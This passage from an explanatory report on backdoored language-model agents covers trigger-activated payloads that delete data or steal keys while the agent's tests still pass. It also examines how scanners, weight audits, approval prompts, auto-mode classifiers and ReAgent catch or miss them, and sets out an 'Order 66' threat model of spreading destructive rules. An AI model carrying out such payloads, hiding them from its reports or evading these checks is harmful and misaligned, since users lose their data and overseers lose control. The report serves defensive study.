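The GPT row covers two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and its planning figure comes from a single attack method. The averages cover question answering, coding and simulated driving. They exclude a web-shopping task on which no attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini more than 9% of the time, so they depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

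The coding task is the closest to a terminal agent's work, and its attacks aimed at destructive operations such as deleting a database. Attacks through memory succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 80% to 87% of triggered coding tasks, compared with the Claude average of 55%. The agent passed the coding tests 76% of the time without an attack and 78% to 85% under these attacks. A developer who looked only at test results would see no sign of them, as with the backdoored models that finish the user's work.

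### Where to look, what to replace and who must act

A session's trace helps distinguish these attacks from a backdoor in the weights. A model with backdoored weights issues a tool call that no instruction in its context calls for. In the 0DIN demonstration, the tool call follows a recommendation in an error message. A Miasma hook needs no tool call from the model because the harness starts the command itself, so a monitor that checks only the model's output would miss it.

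Unlike a model checkpoint, which contains only numbers, Miasma's settings files and ClawTrojan's planted rules are text that a person or a program can read before an agent does. Kurmi advises developers to inspect a downloaded project's tool settings before opening it in an editor.

Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights, whatever the trigger, provided the replacement doesn't descend from the same checkpoint. It would not have stopped Miasma's hooks, which didn't depend on the model's obedience. When an attack does depend on an uncorrupted model following malicious instructions, switching models can change how often it succeeds. The planning attack in *BackdoorAgent* worked about four times as often on the GPT models as on Claude, but memory attacks worked often on every model family, and all three undefended agents in ClawTrojan failed on most steps.

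A company that discovers a backdoored model can withdraw it without anyone else's help, though it still has to repair whatever the payload did. With a poisoned repository, the owner has to remove the files and secure the account, the hosting site may have to block access, and everyone who opened a copy has to clean their machine and replace their credentials. If Kurmi's second explanation is right, one contributor's infected machine was enough to bring the worm back to a project that Microsoft had already dealt with. Replacing the model doesn't remove a rule planted in a workspace, since the new model would read the same files. The rule stays until someone finds and deletes it.

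### Backdoored models outside the laboratory

Miasma is a documented incident with a date, a known target and files that analysts could examine. Researchers have reported no comparable incident in which a model with backdoored weights attacked the user of a terminal agent, but their checks were narrow. Dong and colleagues searched one platform for reports of trojaned adapters. Matsuoka's review, which ran to 5 August 2026, looked for dormant implants that had led to coordinated destruction by many agents. Microsoft said it had seen no attacker use the Lazarus technique, which is only one way of planting a backdoor.

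A real case could be hard to recognize. Someone who found a strange command in an agent's log might blame a prompt injection or a mistake by the model, and would have no suspicious file to send to an analyst.

Attackers may also have had little reason to take this route. Access to one contributor's account let Miasma's operators target four widely used tools with a few lines of settings, while Kerkoporta took a large teacher model and two stages of training. The two methods could be combined, though. The durabletask attack shows that an outsider can add files to a well-known project, which is one way to put Kerkoporta's trigger where an agent would encounter it. A single odd word in a folder would attract much less attention than a 4.6-megabyte script.

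## Finding and removing a backdoor before deployment

Users can't spot a backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint by reading the file, the way they could with Miasma's scripts. They have to examine the model itself, ideally before connecting it to a shell.

### Why good scores prove little

A benchmark rarely contains the trigger, so a good score is little evidence that a model has no backdoor. A tester has to supply the trigger to activate the backdoor, and guessing it without a hint is impractical. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives more than 32 trillion possible three-token sequences. Trying 1,000 of them a second would take more than 1,000 years, and a real trigger may be longer or depend on a date or a tool.

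The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle in which entrants looked for backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Entrants had the full weights and access to the running models. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the entrant zxsimon describes setting up an automated assistant to send the models varied prompts, and lists this among the ideas that "didn't quite work".

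Knowing a backdoor's payload, the bad action it causes, is not always enough to find its trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from known payloads and looked for triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then interpreted that change to infer the trigger. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

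### The signs that Microsoft's scanner uses

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a method that narrows the search by getting the model to output its poisoned training data (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The method relies on language models memorizing parts of what they train on. The researchers give the suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model writes something a user might have said in its training data, and a backdoored model often writes out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. In 12 backdoored models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely and more often than clean ones.

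This produces a lot of text, most of it harmless. To pick out the trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues use three effects that a trigger has when they place it in front of an unrelated question:

- **Attention.** Attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the question's tokens largely ignore them.
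- **Entropy.** Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. It is zero when the model is certain of one token and about 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes it towards zero.
- **Divergence.** The answer that the model would normally have given becomes very unlikely.

For a candidate trigger $x$ and a set $P$ of test questions, the scanner combines them into one score:

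$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each effect, and a low score is suspicious. The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, extracts recurring fragments, and scores short sequences from them. It then prepends each of the ten lowest-scoring sequences to 24 simple questions. If a sequence makes the answers to different questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. The scan requires no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or payload.

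Backdoors are also fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger is often enough to set them off. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the original trigger could make backdoored models give harmful answers. A scanner can therefore succeed without reconstructing the whole trigger. The scanner also caught all of the Phi-4-mini models, even though they were less fuzzy than the others, and recovered their triggers exactly in the fixed-phrase tests.

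### How often the scanner was right

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the payload was a fixed hostile phrase. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the scanner counted these as found if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

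| Model | Fixed phrase: found | Insecure code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | – |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Downloaded models | 2 of 2 | – |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It missed the other fixed-phrase backdoors because the trigger didn't stand out among the recurring fragments or didn't reach the top ten. In one of the insecure-code models, the candidate trigger that worked looked nothing like the real one.

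The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in the fixed-phrase test, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

### Ordinary words and commands

The tests did not include a backdoor that issues a tool call, but the method might work on one. A payload that always runs the same command is close to a fixed phrase, the kind of payload Microsoft says the scanner handles best. Detection would be harder, though, because the test questions come with no tools, so a backdoor that needs a shell or a particular harness would stay inactive even if the scanner had the right trigger. Many backdoored agents also do the user's work while carrying out the payload, so their answers to different questions would still differ, and the similarity score could stay below the threshold.

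The scanner's performance on ordinary-string triggers is harder to judge. The closest example is the year in the insecure-code test, which the scanner mostly handled. A company's name in a file path could also recur in the extracted text if the model had memorized enough poisoned examples. But Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues planted their path trigger through pretraining documents. These documents were not conversations, so a prompt that imitates the start of a conversation may not extract them. The scanner would probably fail on the length trigger of Wen and colleagues, which has no words to recover, and on Lazarus, which edits neurons directly and so leaves few if any memorized examples.

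One outside test suggests that the scanner is weak at finding triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor activates when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. However, the test used only one sampling setting, while the full scanner uses 510, and the test did not run the scanner's later steps.

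Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger, which would remove the fuzziness. Syros and colleagues already did something similar by pairing each poisoned trace with a clean twin. Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can access a model only through an online service can't use it.

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Matsuoka describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In experiments on sleeper agents, probes distinguished cases where the model was about to misbehave from normal ones almost perfectly. Probes can detect this only when the trigger is present, so they are better suited to monitoring a running agent than to testing it before release.

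### Auditing the weights

A defender can also ignore the trigger and look for signs of tampering in the weights. Each neuron that Lazarus overwrites must outweigh everything else in the model that favours other tokens. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for the traces this leaves in the last layer. Three of its five measurements come from the design of the attack, and check for a neuron with an unusually long output vector, a neuron whose output points at a single token, and two sets of weights that point in nearly the same direction. The other two came from language models' inspections of the weights, and combine the sizes of a neuron's three weight vectors.

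The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted a simple classifier on about 70% of them and tested it on the remaining 35 edited and 31 unedited checkpoints, without giving it the original model for comparison.

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three from the attack's design | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Two from language models' inspections | 91.4% | 32.3% |
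| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

At its best, the classifier caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The test was also easier than a real search would be. All 114 edited checkpoints came from the same three original models, so the classifier had trained on close relatives of the ones it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues say they haven't tested it on other kinds of edit. There is no obvious reason to expect it to work on Kerkoporta, where training changed the model much more broadly.

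They also gave each checkpoint to two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to examine it. Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints as tampered with and wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean ones, but it gave no verdict on nearly all the rest, so it almost never cleared a model. Opus flagged 56% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged two clean ones, but it labeled 41% of the edited checkpoints clean.

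In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one checkpoint, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of them. In another session, it was given the clean version of the same model and mistook a normal feature for tampering.

Comparing a checkpoint with the original model it supposedly comes from gives better evidence, if the original is available. If the seller says the checkpoint is an unchanged copy, the two files should match exactly, and any difference needs explaining. If the seller says it is a fine-tuned or compressed version, nearly all the weights will differ, and Zeng and colleagues advise looking for a few neurons that changed far more than the others. They don't report how often this works. The comparison would reveal little about a backdoor that training had spread through the weights, and nothing about one already in the original.

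A signed record of a model's history helps a buyer find the right original and detect later changes. But a signature proves only who signed the file, not that the model is safe.

### What a flag is worth

Nobody knows what share of public checkpoints contain a backdoor, but it is probably small, and that changes what an alarm means. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 has a Lazarus edit. The detector catches about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints and also flags about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones. That is about 97 false alarms for every edited checkpoint in the hub, or 106 for every one it catches. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really has an edit is

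$$\Pr[\text{edited} \mid \text{flag}] = \frac{0.914 \times 0.001}{0.914 \times 0.001 + 0.097 \times 0.999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The flag raises the chance that the model has a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.9%. That justifies a closer look but not an accusation against its publisher. Deleting every flagged checkpoint from a hub would remove nearly a tenth of the clean ones.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If Astra also classified the flagged checkpoint as tampered with, and its errors were independent of the detector's, the chance that the checkpoint had been tampered with would rise to about 40%. That estimate is uncertain because both methods examine the same weights, so their errors may not be independent, and because Astra's false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm. Comparing the checkpoint with its original would be a better next step because it would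 add new evidence.

The calculation also depends on where the checkpoint came from. One in 1,000 may be too low a starting estimate for a copy from an unknown account that promises unusual abilities, in which case a flag would be more likely to be correct.

### The checks proposed for Sleeper Cell

Pallakonda and colleagues proposed several ways to detect their date-triggered model, but they didn't test any of them as a detector. One was to watch for a drop in TruthfulQA scores, which clean fine-tuning can also cause.

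Another proposal was to run the model at a high temperature, where its choice of tokens is more random, and look for signs of the attack in its replies. They argued that the model is more likely to reveal the attack this way, but their figures offer little support. The finished model's replies mentioned the upload in 0.16% of triggered tests across all temperatures, or about three replies in nearly 1,900. Most of these replies came when the user had asked for a particular kind of log and the model included part of the payload in a suggested command. A defender would also have to set the date to the right year to see them, because the tests covered only triggered requests.

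High temperatures may be more useful to a tester who reads the commands instead of the replies. The false-trigger rate in *SilentCall* was at least 2% at the highest temperature. A tester who ran 200 ordinary requests there would have about a 98% chance of seeing the upload, without knowing anything about the date. The tester would also have to try low temperatures, because the false triggers in *Sleeper Cell* clustered there.

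The paper's third proposal is for companies to require signatures on model files and reject unverified adapters. This would stop a stranger's adapter from getting in unnoticed. It would not help a user who downloads a complete model with the attacker's adapter already merged into it, and the paper describes distributing such models as an easy way to spread the attack.

### Planting one backdoor to remove another

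Earlier attempts to train a backdoor away failed mostly because the clean examples never contained the trigger. In August, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Most of the team works at the software company ServiceNow, and two members, Boisvert and Puri, built the poisoned web and customer-service agents.

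One study tested backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acting as an agent on simulated tasks in banking, office work and daily life. The triggers were ordinary facts about the user or the request, such as a city, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style. The payloads included transferring money, deleting a folder of keys and emailing an outsider. Before any treatment, the backdoors worked almost every time and had no false triggers.

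The first step alone, planting the defender's backdoor, erased about 56% of the hidden backdoors across 115 experiments. Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as erased if its success rate falls to 5% or less and its trigger has not taken on the defender's action. They report the other outcomes as 19 rerouted, 10 partly surviving and 15 fully surviving. These add up to 44, which fits the 56% only if they are percentages, because 44 out of 115 experiments would leave 62% erased.

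In rerouting, the attacker's trigger survives but produces the defender's payload. Suppose the attacker's backdoor transfers money when the user is in one city, and the defender trains the model to delete a decoy file when the user is in another. After this training, the agent may delete the decoy file instead of transferring money when the user is in the first city. If the defender chose a harmless action, rerouting makes the backdoor much less dangerous, and seeing that action at an unexpected moment could reveal the attacker's trigger.

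The second step, training away the defender's backdoor, removed almost all the hidden backdoors that remained after the first. The table shows how many hidden backdoors ended with a success rate below 5%. Several of these counts probably include backdoors that the first step had already removed.

| Hidden backdoors and treatment | Removed |
|---|---|
| One, then both steps, training the model to ignore the known trigger | 21 of 22 |
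| One, then both steps, training it to name the known trigger and refuse | 14 of 18 |
| Several together, first step only | 28 of 78 |
| Several together, then both steps | 19 of 21 |
| Several together, with the defender told one real trigger | 52 of 60 |

Planting two to four backdoors together made them harder to erase. The first step removed only 36% of them, and most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly working. An attacker who controls the training could easily add spare backdoors. Even when Huang and colleagues gave the defender one of the real triggers to train away, 8 of the 60 other backdoors still worked more than 5% of the time. Counting a backdoor as removed when its rate falls below 5% is generous, because an agent may meet the trigger many times.

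The hidden backdoor never fully survived when the defender's trigger was of the same kind as the attacker's, for example when both were cities or both were languages. This may be largely due to the experiment's design, in which every backdoor made the model write a short announcement before acting, and all triggers of one kind shared the same announcement. Training the model to follow that announcement with a new action would naturally replace the old action. A real attacker could use different wording or no announcement, so a defender could not count on this overlap.

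### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

After being trained to refuse, the three models tested still announced the known trigger every time but no longer carried out the payload. A model can evidently learn to recognize a trigger separately from acting on it. Checking for signs of recognition would therefore flag such a model even though it would pass a test for the payload alone.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar division in a simpler backdoor that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. The study decomposed the models' internal activity into features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the response, while suppressing different features stopped the switch. A defender who disabled only the feature that best detects a trigger could therefore leave the harmful behaviour intact.

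Huang and colleagues examined one of their models with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model towards. Before treatment, words related to the trigger dominated the last third of the layers. Afterwards, the model answered normally when given the attacker's trigger, but some of those words still ranked in the top ten at intermediate layers. These traces are hard to interpret because the same words were prominent in the untreated model when the trigger was absent. The researchers had also calibrated the lens on examples that included the poisoned data, which a real defender wouldn't have. They didn't test whether later training could reconnect the traces to the payload.

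The treatment has drawbacks. The defender's backdoor survived in 3 of 40 runs, with success rates of 1% to 2%, so a defender could add a weak backdoor to a model that had none. The gentler version of the second step lowered ordinary task performance by about four points on average. In separate tests, some training settings that planted a backdoor also left the agent almost unable to do its normal work.

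Huang and colleagues tested only one model and one set of simulated tools, and they consider the lack of tests on other agent software the most important gap. Their agents called functions such as "transfer money" and never worked in a live terminal. A backdoor with a trigger buried in a long command log and a payload written as a shell command could respond differently to the same treatment. Deleting neurons that do little on ordinary text might be a simpler way to remove a Lazarus edit, because it could delete the altered neurons, but Zeng and colleagues say their results don't establish this. If a trusted copy of the original model exists, using it is more reliable than trying to repair the suspect model.

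## Limiting what a triggered agent can do

A company that can't establish whether a model is clean can still limit the damage, because a backdoored terminal agent does its harm through the commands that the harness runs. Zeng and colleagues point out that the scale of a Lazarus attack depends on the agent's permissions and not on the size of the edit. Matsuoka breaks data theft down into five conditions that must all hold:

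$$\text{leak} = S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R.$$

A backdoored agent can steal a secret only if it can reach the secret, the trigger appears, the agent has the authority to act, some route out of the machine is open, and the attacker can receive what comes through. Scanning a model's weights to find what activates the backdoor is unreliable. But whoever deploys the agent directly controls which secrets it can reach, what it has the authority to do, and which routes out of the machine are open, and can limit all three without knowing the trigger.

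### The ordinary controls

The table gives the likely effect of each control on the payloads in the backdoor studies. These estimates are based mostly on how the payloads work, because the studies hardly tested the controls. However, the JFrog researchers found that a locked-down sandbox did not fully contain their model's leak.

| Control | Would stop or limit | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, with credentials out of reach | Theft of keys, deletion outside the project | Deletion of files the agent must be able to edit |
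| Isolation in a disposable environment | Damage to the rest of the computer, lasting hooks | Theft of anything inside, insecure code in the finished work |
| Restricted network access | Downloaded scripts, uploads, remote connections | Deletion, leaks through a permitted site |
| List of allowed commands | Programs that the task never needs | Harmful use of a permitted program |
| Logging | Nothing at the time, but it shortens the attack | Whatever the attacker does outside the harness |
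| Planted false credentials | Nothing, but they reveal theft | Every payload that steals nothing |

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The models in *Sleeper Cell* and the JFrog test took secrets from environment variables, so they would have had nothing useful to send if those variables had contained no secrets. A coding agent must be able to change project files, so least privilege can't prevent it from deleting them. Deleted files can be restored from a backup that the agent's account can't alter.

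Isolation has the best experimental support, though the evidence comes from a related attack. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, a study in which one message made agents in the OpenClaw harness save a hostile instruction, run it and pass it on to other agents. The whole chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. A disposable sandbox cut that to zero, while the best written warning in the prompt only cut success from 65% to 37%. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on. This is probably because, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, someone has to configure every new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

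Network restrictions work best as a short list of permitted destinations, but a list that includes GitHub would still have let through the credentials that the Miasma worm uploaded there. A list of allowed commands has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active Claude Code users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any code in a given programming language, which in practice allows any command.

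A log of commands is important because backdoored models don't mention the payload in their closing message. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it. But once a payload has opened a remote connection, the attacker works outside the harness, and the log doesn't record what they do.

A false credential looks like a real key but gives access to nothing, and its owner gets an alert when someone tries to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so an alert is strong evidence of theft. The alert comes after the theft, so it can't protect real keys stored nearby. False credentials may be more useful before deployment. Matsuoka recommends testing the whole system with planted secrets and decoy targets for deletion, while varying the date, the language and the available tools.

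### Asking a person first

Approval prompts could in principle stop any payload that takes the form of a command, because a person sees the command before it runs, but people nearly always approve. Anthropic first reported a 93% approval rate in Claude Code, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

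Users approve most commands partly because most commands are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous one. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have caught 943 (89.6%).

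Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own files. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single commands, so they evidently pay more attention when asked about the whole task. This doesn't help much against a backdoor, because a payload triggered halfway through the work would not appear in the plan.

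Some coding agents ask whether the user trusts a newly opened project. Accepting can start programs that the project supplies, with the developer's permissions, before the model has done anything. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* covers a May 2026 report on this prompt by the security company Adversa AI, and explains that the default answer is yes in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Anthropic declined the report because it treats acceptance as consent to everything in the project. Adversa AI doesn't dispute that position but argues that the prompt gives developers too little information about what they are accepting.

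### Letting another model decide

Claude Code's auto mode passes most commands to a second model to check before they run. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results that the tools return. Anthropic chose this design so that neither the agent's text nor a hostile file could lead the second model to a bad decision.

The design also helps against a backdoored agent. The second model doesn't share the agent's weights, and a trigger in a file or log never reaches it. An upload to an unknown server looks wrong next to a request to fix a test, whatever caused the upload. But auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the second model, because a person can review the changes later. The second model would therefore not block a payload that writes insecure code into those files.

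Anthropic reports no test with a backdoored agent. In the closest test, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, so that they appeared in the middle of honest work, as a backdoor's payload would. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In earlier tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

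The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against recent Claude models was only 0.09% with no check at all, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to injection, which a backdoored model would not have against its own trigger. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative, because 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The review therefore stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

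In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organization, demonstrated that an attacker could get code past the automatic approval in both Claude Code and Codex when a user asked the agent to check an untrusted project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists Claude Sonnet 5 among the affected models, and the Trajectory Labs test also included Sonnet 5. The two results are compatible because one working attack proves that a bypass is possible, while the test's 72 scenarios measure resistance to a fixed set of attacks that the testers had tuned against an older model.

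The AI Now researchers conclude that human oversight doesn't solve the problem, because tired or hurried people stop reviewing approval prompts. They advise against using any agent that reads untrusted material and can run arbitrary code. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem is a common set-up in which one process handles untrusted data, runs commands and has sensitive access, with only a classifier to guard it. Mahammadli recommends separating these capabilities. Against a backdoor, it is most important to separate command execution from sensitive access, because the trigger may be a date or host name in trusted material.

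### ReAgent

ReAgent, the defence that Li and colleagues built in 2025, relies on the agent's own words, which auto mode discards. It assumes that a triggered agent will be inconsistent somewhere. At each step $k$ the agent writes a thought $t_k$ and takes an action $a_k$, and ReAgent asks whether they match. When the task is over, it has the model reconstruct the user's request from the thoughts alone. It then compares this reconstruction $u'$ with the real request $u$. If $\kappa$ is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 otherwise, ReAgent raises an alarm when

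$$\kappa(t_k, a_k) = 0 \ \text{for some } k, \quad \text{or} \quad \kappa(u, u') = 0.$$

An attacker has trouble passing both checks, because a payload that appears only in the action conflicts with the thought, and one that the thought also mentions appears in the reconstructed request. The agent's own model makes the judgement in both checks, so the defence needs no second model or further training.

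Li and colleagues tested it on agents that handled files in a terminal, edited databases and shopped online. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and the backdoor triggers were ordinary words in the request, such as a common file extension. The table gives the share of malicious behaviour that escaped detection, as a range across the three models, and the share of harmless behaviour that raised an alarm.

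| Task | Escaped, payload in action only | Escaped, payload in thought and action | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

A terminal agent built on the stronger GPT-4o did better, with 12% of attacks escaping detection and 6% false alarms. These are large improvements over the alternatives tested. Having the agent reword the request, for example, left 84% to 99% of the database and shopping attacks working, because the trigger word was part of what the user wanted. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that gives its agent 100,000 tasks would still face about 5,000 false alarms. ReAgent explains each alarm, so a person can dismiss it more quickly.

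The second check runs once the task is complete, which is too late to stop a payload that deletes a folder or steals a key, yet Li and colleagues still count the detection as a success. Only the first check could intervene during the task. Kerkoporta's models would probably pass it, because they state in their reasoning that they will issue the payload and then do so.

A payload that fits the user's request can defeat both checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a shopping agent that favours one brand. The terminal equivalent might be an agent that installs a compromised package when the user asks for any package of that kind. Because the suspect model checks its own behaviour, an attacker could also train it to answer that everything is consistent whenever the trigger is present. Li and colleagues assume that the model can still analyse its behaviour honestly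 and don't test this attack.

### Who is exposed

Anyone who connects a downloaded model to a shell depends on these controls. The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on such models on 20 November 2026. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's three main examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies use Chinese models with downloadable weights for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

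Estimates of how common this is depend on what they count. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60% of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). According to spending data from the company Ramp, 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI in July paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026, *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Neither figure covers companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, so the total is unknown.

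Wide use of a model affects how many people a backdoor would reach if one existed, but it is not evidence of a backdoor. Anysphere told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* attributes this to geopolitical risk, not to the discovery of a backdoor. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks. One of its findings is that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, but that could be true of a model from any country. Matsuoka does not accept national origin as evidence, since someone who later fine-tunes a model or writes an adapter for it could plant a backdoor, whoever made the model.

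The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that models can be hard to trace, because someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a developer can depend on weights that somebody else chose.

Exposure also depends on the model's job. A model that only sorts support messages can produce misleading text, while a coding agent can run commands. DoorDash told the committees that it verifies model files with cryptographic hashes, permits only secure file formats and treats the model's proposed actions as untrusted. Only treating the actions as untrusted would limit a backdoor that was in the weights from the start.

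### The "Order 66" scenario

Matsuoka describes an "Order 66" scenario in which many agents carry the same dormant rule, and a common signal makes them delete everything their credentials can reach. The name comes from the *Star Wars* command that turns an army of clones with hidden implants against its own commanders. The scenario requires that the rule survive until the signal arrives, that the agents have authority over valuable targets, and that recovery fail.

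The attacker also needs a way to reach many agents. A popular checkpoint or add-on could carry the rule from the start, hostile text could add it later to agents' stored memories, or infected agents could pass it to others. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence for each step of the attack.

| Link | Demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| A dormant rule | Backdoors in laboratory models, rules planted in agents' memories | A backdoor in the weights of a released model |
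| Reach | Malicious add-ons in public registries, multi-step spread between agents in a laboratory | Spread across different vendors' agents and organizations |
| A signal | Reconstruction of triggers in experiments, delivery of hostile text by email | Discovery of a destructive trigger in a real system |
| Destructive authority | Harnesses that give agents file, shell and cloud access | Large-scale deletion by agents with a dormant rule |
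| Failed recovery | A laboratory worm that adapted to its targets and copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 computers | Spread that defeats network separation, state resets and offline backups |

In July 2025, an attacker combined two of these links by getting destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The attacker's syntax error made the code fail, which prevented the damage.

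Matsuoka stresses that evidence for each step of an attack chain does not show that the whole chain works. The success rates come from different models and harnesses, and they may not hold when each step depends on the one before. This caution is right for the table, and it also applies to smaller attacks such as Kerkoporta, whose success rates assume that the trigger is already in a file.

The spread between agents has a mathematical threshold, which Matsuoka illustrates with invented numbers. One infected agent with broad network access infects 0.75 others of its kind and 0.40 more isolated agents. One infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 of its own kind. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, because each infects fewer than one of its own. Together they can, because the number of infections grows in each round by a factor that approaches

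$$\rho = \frac{(0.75+0.45)+\sqrt{(0.75-0.45)^2+4(0.40)(0.55)}}{2} \approx 1.09.$$

In the example, isolating messages, protecting stored instructions and removing infected agents faster lower the factor to 0.38, and the outbreak dies out. A company that measured each group of agents separately would miss the danger.

A backdoor in a popular checkpoint doesn't need to spread this way, because every download carries a copy. If its trigger is a date, it doesn't need a signal either. Filtering messages and separating agents would then not prevent activation. The defender would have to rely on the agents' limited authority and on backups that the agents can't access.
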